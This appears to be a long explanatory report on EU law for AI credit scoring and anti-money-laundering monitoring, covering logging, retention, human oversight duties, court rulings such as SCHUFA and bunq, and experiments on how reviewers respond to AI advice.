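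For a scorecard, the bank can avoid most of the conflict by logging the values the model used instead of the documents they came from. Marta's four inputs reveal much less than a year of payments. The copy of her bureau report is more intrusive, but the bank could keep only the lines on missed payments. It could also store her name separately from the log entry and restrict access to the file that links them. An engineer looking for faults would not need to know who she is, though the entry would still be personal data because the bank could reconnect it to her.

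Restricted access also fits the approach that Commission observers favoured in the discussion of BSI's proposal. They thought that, depending on the situation, the data could stay in a "blackbox" until needed, instead of being sent continuously to an authority.

How long to keep logs is harder to decide. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for deletion schedules. The minimum gives a bank a clear reason to keep logs for six months, but the bank has to show why it needs them for longer. This is fairly easy for a granted loan, because the bank needs the prediction to check the model against whether the borrower repaid. For a refused application, the time limits for complaints and court claims are a better guide, and they differ between countries. The GDPR's right to erasure does not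 require a bank to delete data that it must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

According to VDE, the international draft limits long-term storage to logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes, and allows logs to include user identities only where privacy permits.

The conflict is greatest for the language model, because its inputs are the statements themselves. If the bank deletes them after six months and keeps only the answer, it can show that the model arrived at 35% but not whether that figure was correct. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the list of transactions the model counted as loan repayments. Marta's €140 transfer to her sister would be on it, but her payments to a clinic would not, unless the model had mistaken those for repayments too. The list would not reveal a repayment the model had overlooked, but Marta is unlikely to complain about such an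 omission because it would make her finances look better.

### Would existing bank records pass?

Banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models already keep some of the necessary data. For consumer loans, Article 176 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to store the data they used to assign each loan to a risk class, the estimated probabilities of default, and the identity of borrowers who defaulted. Article 172 requires them to document cases in which an employee overrode the model and who was responsible. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks must also log IT events and protect the logs against tampering. Those logs might show who installed a version of a scoring model and when, but not what the model calculated about a particular applicant.

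Linklaters reports that the EBA found that the Act's duties on monitoring, logging and incident reporting complement existing requirements. For granted loans, a large bank with its own capital models could probably comply by making modest changes, provided its system automatically records the inputs and the model version.

Refused applications are a bigger problem because the CRR's storage rules cover loans on the bank's books, and Marta's application never became one. Many banks still keep refused applications for a while, to answer complaints or to estimate how those people would have repaid, but they may not keep the inputs exactly as the model received them. Banks that buy scores may have only the number the vendor sent. A bank that has added a language model to an older lending process may have logged only the final score, with no record of how the model processed the statements.

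A bank can find such gaps before December 2027 by asking someone outside the lending department to reconstruct ten refusals from a year ago using only the stored records. If that person cannot tell which model version scored an applicant, or gets a different score from the same inputs, the records are not good enough to investigate a complaint like Marta's.

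## Human oversight of credit decisions

Loan officer 4471 had Marta's file open for four minutes and confirmed her refusal, according to the log. The AI Act, data protection law, consumer credit law and banking law all give loan officers like this one a role, but they differ on when a person must be involved. Only banking law requires anyone to measure whether that involvement helps.

### The five abilities in Article 14

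Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. No provision requires a person to approve each loan. Article 14 requires a check of every case only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank's app can therefore grant €2,000 loans in under a minute and still comply, as long as people can oversee the system as a whole.

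The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for faults. Officer 4471 should know, for example, that the bank built the scorecard from data on few borrowers with short credit histories, and that two missed payments with the same date and amount are probably one payment listed twice. Nobody reads individual files for the online loan, so its overseers depend on aggregate figures, such as the share of applicants refused each hour, and need to know how large a change should worry them.

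Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. At the loan desk, the bank could have the officer record a view of Marta's file before seeing the score. For the online loan, nobody reviews the score before the decision, but automation bias can still affect the employee who handles a customer's complaint. An employee who reports that the refusal was correct because the same model gave the same 8.3% for the same data has not checked the decision.

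This clause is weakly worded because it requires awareness of over-reliance, not resistance to it. A provider might try to comply by adding one sentence to the instructions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. The bank controls much of that context. For example, if it expects an officer to clear 80 files in an eight-hour day, the officer has six minutes for each applicant.

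The next item on the list is interpreting the output correctly. A score of 4.7% means about 47 of 1,000 borrowers with Marta's characteristics would default. The difference between 4.9% and 5.1% determines whether the loan is approved, although it is almost meaningless for any one borrower. A reason code such as "missed payments" identifies what raised the score, but it does not prove that Marta missed any. For the online loan, complaint handlers need this skill most, because they may be the first employees to look at the case.

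The power to override applies "in any particular situation", so Officer 4471 must be able to set aside the model's 8.3% score and also to refuse someone the model would accept. If the software let officers confirm a refusal with one click but required a written case and two signatures for an approval, they would still have the power to override a refusal, but few would use it. An online lender has to create the opportunity to override, for example by holding applications with scores between 4.5% and 5.5% for a person to decide, and by letting staff reopen refusals.

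The last ability is to stop the system, through a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A branch can assess applications by hand until engineers have fixed the fault. Online, a safe state would keep new applications waiting, because refusing them all by default would do the harm the stop was meant to prevent. Someone with the authority to stop the system also has to be on duty. If a faulty data feed starts at 10 p.m. on a Friday and nobody with that authority is on duty until 9 a.m. on Monday, a bank with 3,000 applications a month will score about 250 people on wrong data.

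When several AI tools work in sequence, a check at the end may come too late. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that people should check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). In Marta's case, the language model mistook transfers to her sister for loan repayments. An officer at the end of the process would see plausible-looking figures, with repayments of 35% of income and a risk of 5.3%. An employee who saw the transactions the model had counted could find the mistake in seconds.

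### Competent staff, and why a reviewer does not change the class

The provider of a credit-scoring system has to make human oversight possible. Article 26(2) requires the bank that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide that covers hiring tools, recommends training in algorithmic decision-making and an override option for every automatic rejection. Both measures would also suit a lender.

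Authority is the hardest of these conditions to verify. An officer may have the formal right to overrule the model but still expect trouble for doing so, particularly if the approved borrower later defaults. Some banks may also have fewer staff. Insurance Journal reports that HSBC is looking into cutting around 20,000 jobs and that Nordea plans to cut as many as 1,500 as it shifts tasks to AI, though Nordea says it maintains appropriate human oversight in critical processes. The article does not break these figures down by role, so they are not evidence that loan review will suffer, but it is reasonable for a supervisor to ask how many files each remaining reviewer handles.

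A bank cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because point 5(b) applies regardless of who makes the final decision. The clause on automation bias supports this reading, because it refers to high-risk systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions made by people. The model that produced Marta's 8.3% is therefore high-risk, however many of its refusals officer 4471 overturns.

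### When the score is itself the decision

Under data protection law, whether a person reviews a credit decision can affect which rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right works as a ban in principle, so a lender has to respect it even if the applicant never invokes it. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

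A credit bureau cannot assume that none of this concerns it because the bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21 (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023), which concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the decisions.

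The Court applied the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The processing was solely automated because SCHUFA calculated the score by computer from personal data. The effect was significant because the German court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". A bureau's score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

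The judges also wanted to make sure that applicants could get an explanation of their score. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how the bureau arrived at it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Lenders can change how they use it. If officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low bureau score, the bank clearly draws strongly on the score. If they instead grant 30 of those 100 loans after looking at payslips and account statements, the bureau can argue much more convincingly that its score is only one piece of evidence. The court did not set a refusal rate above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on the score.

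The ruling applies less directly to Marta's bank, which scores her with its own model and employs the officer who confirms the result. Its relevance depends on whether officer 4471's four-minute review is enough to keep the decision from being solely automated. Data protection authorities have long held that a token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. This is close to the test in Article 26(2), so evidence that reviewers change results would help the bank under both laws. If they never do, the bank needs one of the three exceptions, and "necessary for a contract" is open to challenge because banks made loans for centuries without automated decisions.

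### A review on request

The right to human intervention in Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, applies however much the officer contributed. It includes the rights to receive an explanation, express a view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Marta can therefore ask for a review even though officer 4471 has already looked at her file.

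The article does not require a different person to carry out the review, and it sets no deadline. If officer 4471 reopened the same file for another four minutes, the bank could say it had responded, although national law may set stricter conditions.

Article 18 also allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. An officer who believes Marta's account of the duplicated payment should therefore correct the data and get a new result of 4.7%, rather than approve the loan on the original result of 8.3%. The officer may consider relevant facts that the model lacks, such as a contract for a better-paid job, but the bank must verify them where necessary. For consumer loans, the article also prohibits an assessment based exclusively on credit history, even if a person reviews the result.

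| Law | When it applies | What people must do | Effect of adding a genuine reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | While a high-risk system is in use | Monitor the system and be able to override or stop it | The system stays high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated and significant | Intervene at the applicant's request, if the lender relies on contract or consent | The decision may fall outside the article |
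| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment involves automated processing | Explain, listen and review, at the applicant's request | The applicant can still request a review |

### Overrides in banking law

Banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models have had rules on human review for years. Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, in the January 2024 text on EUR-Lex (2024), requires them to complement a statistical model with human judgement and oversight. Reviewers must try to find and limit errors that come from the model's weaknesses, and must take into account all relevant information that the model doesn't use. This describes the reviewer's task more precisely than the AI Act does.

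Article 172 requires the bank to record overrides and to define the situations in which an employee may override the model's inputs or outputs. The bank must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, including those overridden by each person. For example, if an officer moves 60 borrowers into a better risk class and nine of them default, the bank should compare that result with those of other officers. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for individual overseers.

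The EBA's 2017 guidelines on these models distinguish overrides of inputs from overrides of outputs (passage reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters*, 2017). If the officer changes Marta's missed payments from two to one, he or she overrides an input, and the model recalculates her risk. If the officer leaves the two payments in place but moves Marta to a better class, he or she overrides the output. Input overrides are usually easier to check later because they identify the supposed mistake. Banks that add human judgement to the estimates themselves must analyse its effect on the model's performance, according to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017).

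These rules would give a bank much of the evidence it needs for Article 14. However, they cover only loans the bank has made, so the analysis does not show when an officer wrongly refuses good borrowers. They also count only a change to a risk class as an override, so an officer who accepts the class but makes an exception to the lending policy may not appear in the figures.

### What people do with AI advice

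The largest directly relevant experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources, would correct a discriminatory AI system and whether they would accept a fair one.

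The researchers began by recruiting 528 members of the public as applicants. In a task that imitated a loan, each applicant received the equivalent of €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to pay back. In a task that imitated a job, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. The researchers used the results to train two models for each task. The "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the loan task from 92% to 85%.

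The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. As an incentive, those from banking earned what one of their chosen applicants had paid back. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of the 1,411 professionals to decide alone, 474 to get advice from the fair model and 477 to get advice from the generic one. The advice graded each characteristic, showing what counted for and against an applicant. The researchers told both advised groups which model they had, and warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

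The warning made no measurable difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They followed neither model very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

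The advice still influenced who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Advice that is consistently biased in one direction can change the result for a whole group, even if reviewers reject much of it. A bank could therefore report that its officers often disagree with the model and still pass on the model's bias.

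The experiment differed from real lending in several ways. The professionals compared two strangers, whereas a loan officer usually judges one applicant against a cut-off, and they could not phone anyone or request a document. A trust game over a few euros is also a rough substitute for repaying €12,000. But the participants' jobs involved similar work, and the 13 who volunteered for follow-up interviews recognised the situation. These interviewees tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether they had been right.

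Participants in an American hiring experiment followed AI recommendations far more often. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how University of Washington researchers had participants choose three of five candidates to interview, once without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and names or memberships signalled their race. Participants followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Even among people who rated the AI as poor, choices shifted by nearly 50 percentage points in some of the severely biased conditions.

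The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap between 55% and 90%. The candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in the files gave participants a reason to disagree, whereas the European professionals saw applicants who differed in income, education and other respects. If that is right, loan officers need the bureau report to have grounds for disagreeing with the score.

Human reviewers' disagreement with a system is useful only if they disagree in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a paper on college admissions, reviews earlier research on when people override recommendations. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, the ones oversight is most needed to correct. In Kentucky, judges who received a recommended default based on risk scores overrode it in favour of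 harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. But the paper also mentions a case in which experts corrected wrongly calculated scores, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

There is less evidence on lenders, and it is mostly discouraging. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a design in which the loan officer sees a yellow flag whenever the model is unsure, and then decides. Citing earlier research, it reports that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. Its main concern is that officers will refuse applicants the model would have accepted. It also finds little reason to expect that accepting applicants the model would have refused will help under-represented groups.

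Results from college advising are more favourable. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive but not confirmatory evidence that students did better because advisers used their discretion alongside an algorithm. An adviser can talk to a student and learn things that are not in the data. Most loan officers could likewise talk to an applicant, but an officer with four minutes per file has little time to phone one.

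### Does a duty of oversight excuse poor models?

Findings like these support an objection to the whole approach. If reviewers seldom catch a model's errors, requiring them by law may mainly make bad models look acceptable. A bank could keep a faulty scorecard, tell the supervisor that a trained officer checks every refusal, and blame the officer for errors in a calculation that someone else designed. Applicants would be no better protected. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and think a reviewer relieves them of worrying about the AI. The Joint Research Centre's own summary on the EU Policy Lab blog (2025) concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

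Article 14 of the Act describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider therefore cannot defend a biased scorecard by pointing to a human reviewer. But while the "appropriate" level of accuracy remains undefined, a lender will be tempted to cite its reviewers as the reason a mediocre scorecard is good enough.

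The objection is also weaker for individual mistakes than for biased models. No amount of work on the scorecard would have revealed that the bureau had listed Marta's late payment twice, but a person could have found the error by comparing the two account numbers. The people these tools mark as risky may also want someone to look at their case. *Discretion in the Loop* cites research in which they said they strongly preferred human discretion to a decision by algorithm.

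Gaudeul and colleagues do not propose abolishing reviewers either. They want organisations to write clear guidelines on when to override the system, monitor overrides for bias, and tell reviewers how their decisions turned out. This seems the right response to the evidence, although it requires more of a bank than Article 14 does. The experiments give little reason to presume that reviewers improve decisions, so a bank should have to show that its reviewers do.

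### How a bank could show that its oversight works

Training certificates and a written override policy would show that a bank has set up oversight, but not whether anyone catches errors. The override rate is easy to extract from the logs, but it can also mislead, because a very low rate may mean either that officers accept the model's outputs automatically or that the model is seldom wrong.

A better test uses files with known errors. The bank copies old refused applications, inserts an error into 100 of the copies, such as a missed payment counted twice, and mixes these with 100 refusals it has checked and found correct. Officers review all 200 without knowing which is which. No real applicant is affected. Suppose two teams take the test, and each normally reviews 600 refusals a month, 30 of them based on wrong data.

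| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files overturned in the test | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Correct refusals overturned in the test | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Expected overrides in a normal month | about 47 | 90 |
| Wrong refusals corrected in a normal month | 18 of 30 | 4 or 5 of 30 |

Team B overrides the model almost twice as often as Team A, but it overturns wrong and correct refusals at the same rate, as it would if it picked them at random. Team A corrects 18 wrong refusals a month. Team B would still look more independent in a report to the supervisor because it overrides the model more often.

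Telling the teams apart by waiting for defaults, as banking law requires for overridden loans, would take much longer. If the wrongly refused applicants have a true risk of 4.7% and the others 8.3%, about 6.9% of the borrowers approved by Team A would default, against 8.1% for Team B. After a year of lending and another year of waiting, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Both rates are also above the bank's 5% cut-off, so a manager who looked only at losses might abolish both teams, including the better one.

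Overrides that lead to a refusal need a different method because no repayments follow. The bank could give a second officer a random sample of these cases without revealing the first officer's decision. If the two officers agree no more often than they would by chance, the refusals probably reflect the officer more than the applicant. Lending to some of the refused applicants would give stronger evidence, but consumer credit law allows it only where the assessment indicates they are likely to repay.

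The bank should also compare applicants with similar scores. If officers approve 10% of long-term residents whose scores are just above the cut-off but only 4% of newcomers with the same scores, their discretion widens the gap between the groups, unless something else in the files explains the difference. Reviewers can detect this only if the logs record the direction of each override and the reason for it.

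Nobody reviews individual files for the online loan, so the equivalent there is a drill. Engineers introduce a fault into a test copy of the system without warning the overseers, then time how long they take to notice it and halt scoring. At 3,000 applications a month, about four people apply every hour. If the team took two hours in a real failure, about eight applicants would be scored on wrong data, and the bank would know whom to contact.

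## Documentation, logging and human review in anti-money-laundering systems

The AI Act requires technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight for credit-scoring systems, but not for ordinary transaction monitoring, which Annex III does not list as high-risk. Yet an analyst who reviews flagged cash deposits does much the same job as a loan officer who reviews a flagged credit application, since both decide whether the software's flag is justified.

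The main law for such tools will be the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624). It applies from 10 July 2027, almost five months before the AI Act's duties for credit scoring. Until then, banks follow national laws based on an older directive. The GDPR covers both credit scoring and anti-money-laundering systems, and Recital 150 of the AMLR confirms that the regulation's safeguards for automated decisions apply in addition to data protection law.

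| Duty | Credit scoring | Anti-money-laundering monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documentation with nine prescribed points | Internal policies and procedures, in a form the bank chooses |
| Logging | Automatic log, kept for at least six months | Records of checks, transactions and assessments, kept until five years after the customer leaves |
| Human review | People must be able to override and stop the system | A person must intervene meaningfully in certain decisions |
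| Explanation | The applicant can ask for the main reasons | The customer can ask for reasons, except in relation to a suspicion report |
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level, which the provider declares | No level to reach or declare |
| Effect on rights | Assessment sent to an authority | Data protection assessment, which the bank normally keeps to itself |

### When a person has to decide

Article 76(5), reproduced in the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), allows banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling and AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who its customers are and what they use their accounts for. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report. And the following decisions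 need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate:

- entering into, refusing or maintaining a business relationship
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, such as a one-off transfer for someone without an account
- increasing or decreasing the extent of due diligence on a customer.

The decisions that require human intervention include opening an account, even when the bank accepts the customer. If a bank's app checks an identity document, rates the risk and opens an account in five minutes, the bank is entering into a relationship automatically, and on the plain wording a person must intervene. The AI Act has no such rule for loans, so the bank could use the same app to lend a customer €2,000 automatically, but not to open the account that would receive the money. Banks may argue that an employee who sets the acceptance rules and checks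 a sample of the results intervenes enough, but this is hard to reconcile with the words "any decision" in the article.

Reviewing changes in due diligence may take even more work. Suppose a model re-rates a million customers every month and moves 30,000 of them into a class with stricter or lighter checks. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. A bank that cannot afford this will probably re-rate customers less often or let reviewers approve long lists at a glance. The article does not define "meaningful", but a reviewer who approves 500 changes in an hour can hardly ensure that each one is accurate. Planting errors in some files, as in the test for loan officers, would show whether reviewers catch them.

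Article 76(5) does not list raising an alert, closing one or delaying a regular customer's payment. A tool could therefore flag the café owner's deposits, compare them with the café's usual takings and close the alert without any employee seeing it. The GDPR may still require human involvement if a delayed payment significantly affects the customer, for instance because the café cannot pay its staff.

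### What the bunq case settled

Bunq, a Dutch online bank, had already gone to court over automated customer checks, challenging the Dutch central bank's finding that Bunq's customer due diligence was inadequate. One dispute was about how a bank learns the purpose of a new account. The central bank expected more information from each customer at the start, while Bunq relied more on data analysis, including AI, and on watching how customers used their accounts.

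In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, decided this point in bunq's favour. It found that Dutch law required banks to achieve a result but left them some freedom in how to do so, and that the central bank had not adequately shown that bunq's method fell short. The tribunal upheld some of the central bank's other criticisms, including those of bunq's checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers and their families.

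The bunq ruling requires the supervisor to explain why a particular method fails to meet the law, so a supervisor cannot reject a method merely because it differs from the usual one. The ruling is sometimes cited as permission to use AI, but it is narrower than that, because the tribunal did not certify that bunq's models were accurate. The ruling also did not excuse poor work after an alert. In 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million for not properly investigating signs of possible money laundering in 2021 and early 2022.

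The AMLR will also leave less room for bunq's argument, because Article 25 sets out a specific list rather than an open standard. It lists information that a bank must obtain, where necessary, before it accepts a customer, including the expected transactions and the source of the money. A bank could still argue that its data make a question unnecessary.

### Records of alerts and of silence

Article 77 of the AMLR requires banks to keep due diligence documents, transaction records and their assessments of possible suspicions, whether or not an assessment led to a report. Banks must keep these records for five years after the business relationship ends. According to Recital 153, the European Union fixed this period to avoid differences between countries. An authority can ask for up to five more years in individual cases.

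For a long-standing customer, this retention period is far longer than the time a lender has to keep a credit log. If an analyst clears the café owner's alert in September 2027 and the owner leaves the bank in 2040, the bank keeps the assessment until 2045. That helps an investigator who later finds a pattern, but a false alarm can stay on file for 18 years, and another analyst may mistake it for a sign of guilt. The record should therefore state clearly why the analyst cleared the customer.

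The AMLR requires less technical detail in records than an investigation needs. The record of an assessment has to cover the information considered and the result, but no provision expressly requires the model version, the score or the threshold. Payments that never raised an alert leave even less of a record. If police discover in 2030 that a customer laundered money for three years, the bank will have a record of every payment but perhaps no evidence of how its system rated them. Without that evidence, the bank could not tell whether the model gave low scores or someone had set the threshold too high.

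Storage costs do not justify this gap. A million customers who each make 40 payments a month produce 480 million payments a year. If the score, version number and threshold for each payment take up 200 bytes together, a year's log takes up 96 gigabytes. Privacy is a better objection, since the log would hold a suspicion score for every customer, including the great majority who never did anything unusual. A bank could address this by deleting low scores after a year or two and keeping old model versions so that it could recalculate a score if needed.

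### What the bank may not tell the café owner

Article 73 prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it is assessing whether their transactions are suspicious, or that it has reported or will report them. The purpose is to stop suspects from moving money or destroying evidence. EU legislators also limited the sharing of this information between institutions, to protect criminal investigations and the confidentiality of financial intelligence units.

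The ban still allows some explanations. If the bank's software recommends closing the café owner's account because the owner never answered questions about the source of €27,000 in cash, and an employee agrees, the bank can give the unanswered questions as the reason. The owner can then produce the till records and challenge the closure.

If the bank has also reported the owner, it must keep the report secret. It is less clear what else the bank must withhold, because Article 76(5) removes the right to an explanation "in relation to a report" without saying how closely the decision and the report must be connected. On a narrow reading, the owner cannot learn about the report but can still learn which documents were missing. On a broad reading, the owner loses the right to an explanation whenever a report contributed to the closure.

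The broad reading can harm customers whom nobody reported. Suppose the bank closes 100 accounts a month, 30 of them after a report. If it explains the other 70 closures but not these 30, customers who get no explanation can guess that they were reported. The bank's safest course is to send all 100 customers the same vague letter, which denies 70 of them an explanation they are entitled to. The narrow reading avoids this, as long as the bank has a reason for each closure that would stand even without a report.

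The bank could instead show the withheld information to an authority or court, as companies must do with disputed trade secrets in credit scoring. The café owner would not see the report, but the authority or court could check whether the software had matched the owner to the wrong person.

### AMLA's guidelines on automated monitoring

The AMLR contains little detail on how monitoring software should work. Article 26(5) leaves this to guidelines from the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which opened a consultation on a draft on 3 June 2026. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) describes a draft containing general principles, a guideline on keeping customer information current and another on monitoring transactions and activities. More than 1,200 people attended a hearing in July (AMLA, 2026).

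AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, describes how AMLA considered requiring firms to consult specific registers, but chose general principles instead. When a firm has to verify information, it cannot rely on the customer's word alone. If the café owner says that the €25,000 paid for a coffee machine, the analyst should ask for the invoice. The firm should also watch for changes in a corporate customer's ownership, and for networks of companies that may hide who controls the money.

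The June draft would allow monitoring to be manual, automated or a mixture, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), a law firm's summary. Firms were to consider whether machine learning or other advanced tools would help them detect laundering, but having such a tool would not count as proof of effective monitoring. A firm that used one would have to explain its role, functioning and outputs to supervisors, test its monitoring regularly, and validate any material change to its methods. Banks need to check these points against the final text.

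AMLA's draft also addressed the closing of alerts, which Article 76(5) does not cover. It would let firms use software to close an alert only if automated analysis had found nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk. This would stop a bank from closing alerts simply because it has too few analysts. However, the software could still close an alert wrongly if its analysis missed a warning sign, so a bank needs people to recheck a sample of closed alerts.

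PayTechLaw's law blog post *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) highlights two limits on the use of bought-in software. A firm should not adopt a vendor's default settings without validating them, or use a tool for material decisions if it does not understand the tool well enough. A default rule that flags €20,000 in weekly cash might suit a bank whose customers are mostly employees but produce far too many alerts at a bank that serves market traders.

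### Objections from payment firms and privacy campaigners

In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, whose members include PayPal, Revolut and Stripe, supported AI where it demonstrably improves monitoring. It asked AMLA to clarify how far such tools were becoming mandatory. It wanted firms to be required to consider the tools but not to install them, and it wanted supervisors to judge firms by their results rather than their technology. This is sensible for a firm with a few hundred customers, because its staff may notice an odd payment sooner than a model trained on little data.

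Under the draft, a firm did not need to understand a model in full technical detail, but it did need "sufficient information" to oversee, challenge and explain a bought-in tool. The Electronic Money Association, which was also worried about vendors' secrets, argued that a firm should be able to meet this test without seeing source code, model parameters or training data, as long as it understands the tool's assumptions and limits. That is reasonable for most purposes but too generous on training data, because a bank cannot judge whether a tool suits its customers without knowing what kind of customers the vendor trained it on. A description of the training data would be enough for the bank to make that judgment.

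The association also complained about the word "materially", much as the banks did about "appropriate" in the AI Act. AMLA used "materially" for data faults that a firm must document and for behaviour that its system must detect, but did not define it. The association expected national supervisors to interpret the word in different ways.

The Dutch foundation Privacy First (2026) wants AMLA to declare automated risk profiling for crime detection prohibited, arguing that nobody has proved it works and that it leads to discrimination and exclusion. It relies on a 2026 Amnesty International report that calls for such a ban, and on advice from the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism to stop data-driven profiling for fraud and crime. The commission was advising the government, but Privacy First extends the advice to banks, arguing that they perform a public task.

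A complete ban would make it hard for banks to meet their duty to monitor, since no bank can read 480 million payments by hand. It would also cover older rule-based systems, and returning to human judgement would not guarantee equal treatment. But the evidence of discrimination is serious. Privacy First quotes an August 2026 opinion in which the Dutch Council of State, the government's legal adviser, concluded from research that financial institutions sometimes discriminate against people. The council pointed out that someone who cannot get a current account cannot participate fully in society.

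Privacy First also complained that the draft's passage on automated tools never required human intervention to be meaningful. Article 76(5) does require this, and guidelines cannot remove that requirement. But it covers only the decisions listed in the article, so the criticism is justified for closed alerts and delayed payments.

### How good the alerts are

Neither side has good figures on how much laundering the present system prevents. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's report on an October 2026 summit, says that compliance spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that authorities confiscate little, and that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured". According to Privacy First's summary, a March 2026 study of the banking sector's approach by the Netherlands Court of Audit found no evidence that the banks'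 work is effective. This does not show that the work is useless, because payment monitoring may deter some criminals from using banks.

Reports to the authorities are an imperfect measure too. Europol found in 2017 that financial intelligence units investigated about a tenth of the suspicion reports they received. A report that was not investigated may have been groundless, or the unit may have lacked the staff to follow it up.

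*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on data from Norway's largest bank. The data included ordinary transactions, alerts that the bank had investigated but not reported, and cases that it had reported. The model estimated the probability that the bank should report a new transaction, and it did better than the bank's existing approach. Leaving out the unreported alerts, as developers commonly do, could make the results worse. The study is useful because it uses real bank data, but the model was trained and tested on what the bank's own staff had chosen to report. If they had always overlooked one laundering method, transactions using it would have appeared in the training data as legitimate.

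Many vendors now sell AI that triages alerts by sorting them by urgency or closing them. The vendors' figures need careful reading, as an invented example shows. The monitoring system described earlier flagged 800 launderers and 9,990 innocent customers. Suppose a triage tool closes 6,000 of these alerts, 40 of them wrongly.

| | Before triage | After triage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for analysts | 10,790 | 4,790 |
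| Innocent customers among them | 9,990 | 4,030 |
| Launderers among them | 800 | 760 |
| Share of alerts that are launderers | 7% | 16% |

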